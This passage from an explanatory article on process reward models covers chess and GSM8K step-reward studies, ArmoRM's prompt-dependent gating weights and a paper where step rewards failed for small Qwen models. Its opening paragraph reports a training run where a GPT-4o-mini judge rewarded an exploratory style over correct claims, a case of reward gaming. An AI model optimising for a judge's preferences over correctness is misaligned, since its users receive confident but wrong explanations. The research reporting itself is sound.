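Law also lacks an equivalent of Stockfish, so a developer would probably use a language model as the judge. Kim and colleagues tried this in chess, using GPT-4o-mini to score the explanations during training. GPT-4o later rated the resulting explanations 2.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.4 when claims were checked during training. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini rewarded an exploratory, self-questioning style instead of correct statements.

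The researchers repeated the experiment on GSM8K with a separate language model and two signals, correct arithmetic and agreement between the reasoning and the answer. Accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 76.0% when only the answer counted, but the share of correct calculations rose from 65.8% to 90.5%. The approach works in a second domain with checkable claims. Neither experiment tests whether a model trained in one domain reasons better in another.

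### Weights that depend on the prompt

The chess weights change during training but are the same for every position. Preference reward models offer another option, which is to choose the weights by reading the prompt. ArmoRM, a preference reward model from 2024, scores a response on 19 separate qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and safety. A small gating network reads the prompt and sets their weights, so the final score is

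$$R(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, r_k(x, y)$$

where $r_k$ is the response's score for quality *k* and $g_k(x)$ is that quality's weight for prompt $x$. Safety can then count heavily for a question about explosives and very little for one about a spreadsheet.

A similar network could help a PRM used on several subjects. It might give a large weight to factual accuracy for a question about contract law and to correct calculation for one about physics. But the gating network also has to learn these weights from examples. If its training prompts include no law, its weights for a legal question are extrapolated from prompts on other subjects and may be wrong. ArmoRM's main benchmark, RewardBench, mixes chat, safety and reasoning tasks, so a good result there does not show that the weights would suit a subject missing from the training data.

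### When no step reward helped

Adding signals, or weighting them differently, does not always give a language model something to learn from. No step reward worked in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, which trained three small Qwen models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, on two sets of machine-generated problems. One set required solving chains of equations about the prices of dishes, and the other asked whether a conclusion followed from a list of rules. About half of the problems had a missing or altered link, and the correct response to these was to say that the conclusion could not be reached.

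They split the reasoning into steps by sentence, line or explicit marker. They rewarded the reasoning and the answer both separately and in weighted combinations. The step rewards came from a language model's judgments, from matching intermediate values against the correct ones, and from measures of the model's uncertainty. The failure occurred with all three models and on both sets of problems.

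The paper gives no figures for these attempts, so readers can't tell whether some designs came close. The problems were also very hard for such small models. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a language model learns by comparing several of its own solutions to the same problem. When all of them fail and receive the same reward, it learns nothing from the comparison. The researchers had much more success after they added a correct solution to each group. On the equation problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 50.0%, which it could reach by always answering "unknown", to 99.3%.

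The failure seems to conflict with the chess results, where matching claims against correct values worked well. One likely reason for the difference is that the chess models received partial credit for their moves. Each move's reward was its estimated chance of winning, so two wrong moves could earn different rewards and training could make progress from the start.

The failed designs also suggest that one set of weights might not work for many subjects. Even the plausible step rewards differed greatly between equations and logical rules, although both tasks consist of short formal steps that a program can check and so are much more alike than mathematics and law. A weighting scheme can adjust how much each signal counts, but someone still has to find signals that are meaningful in the new subject.
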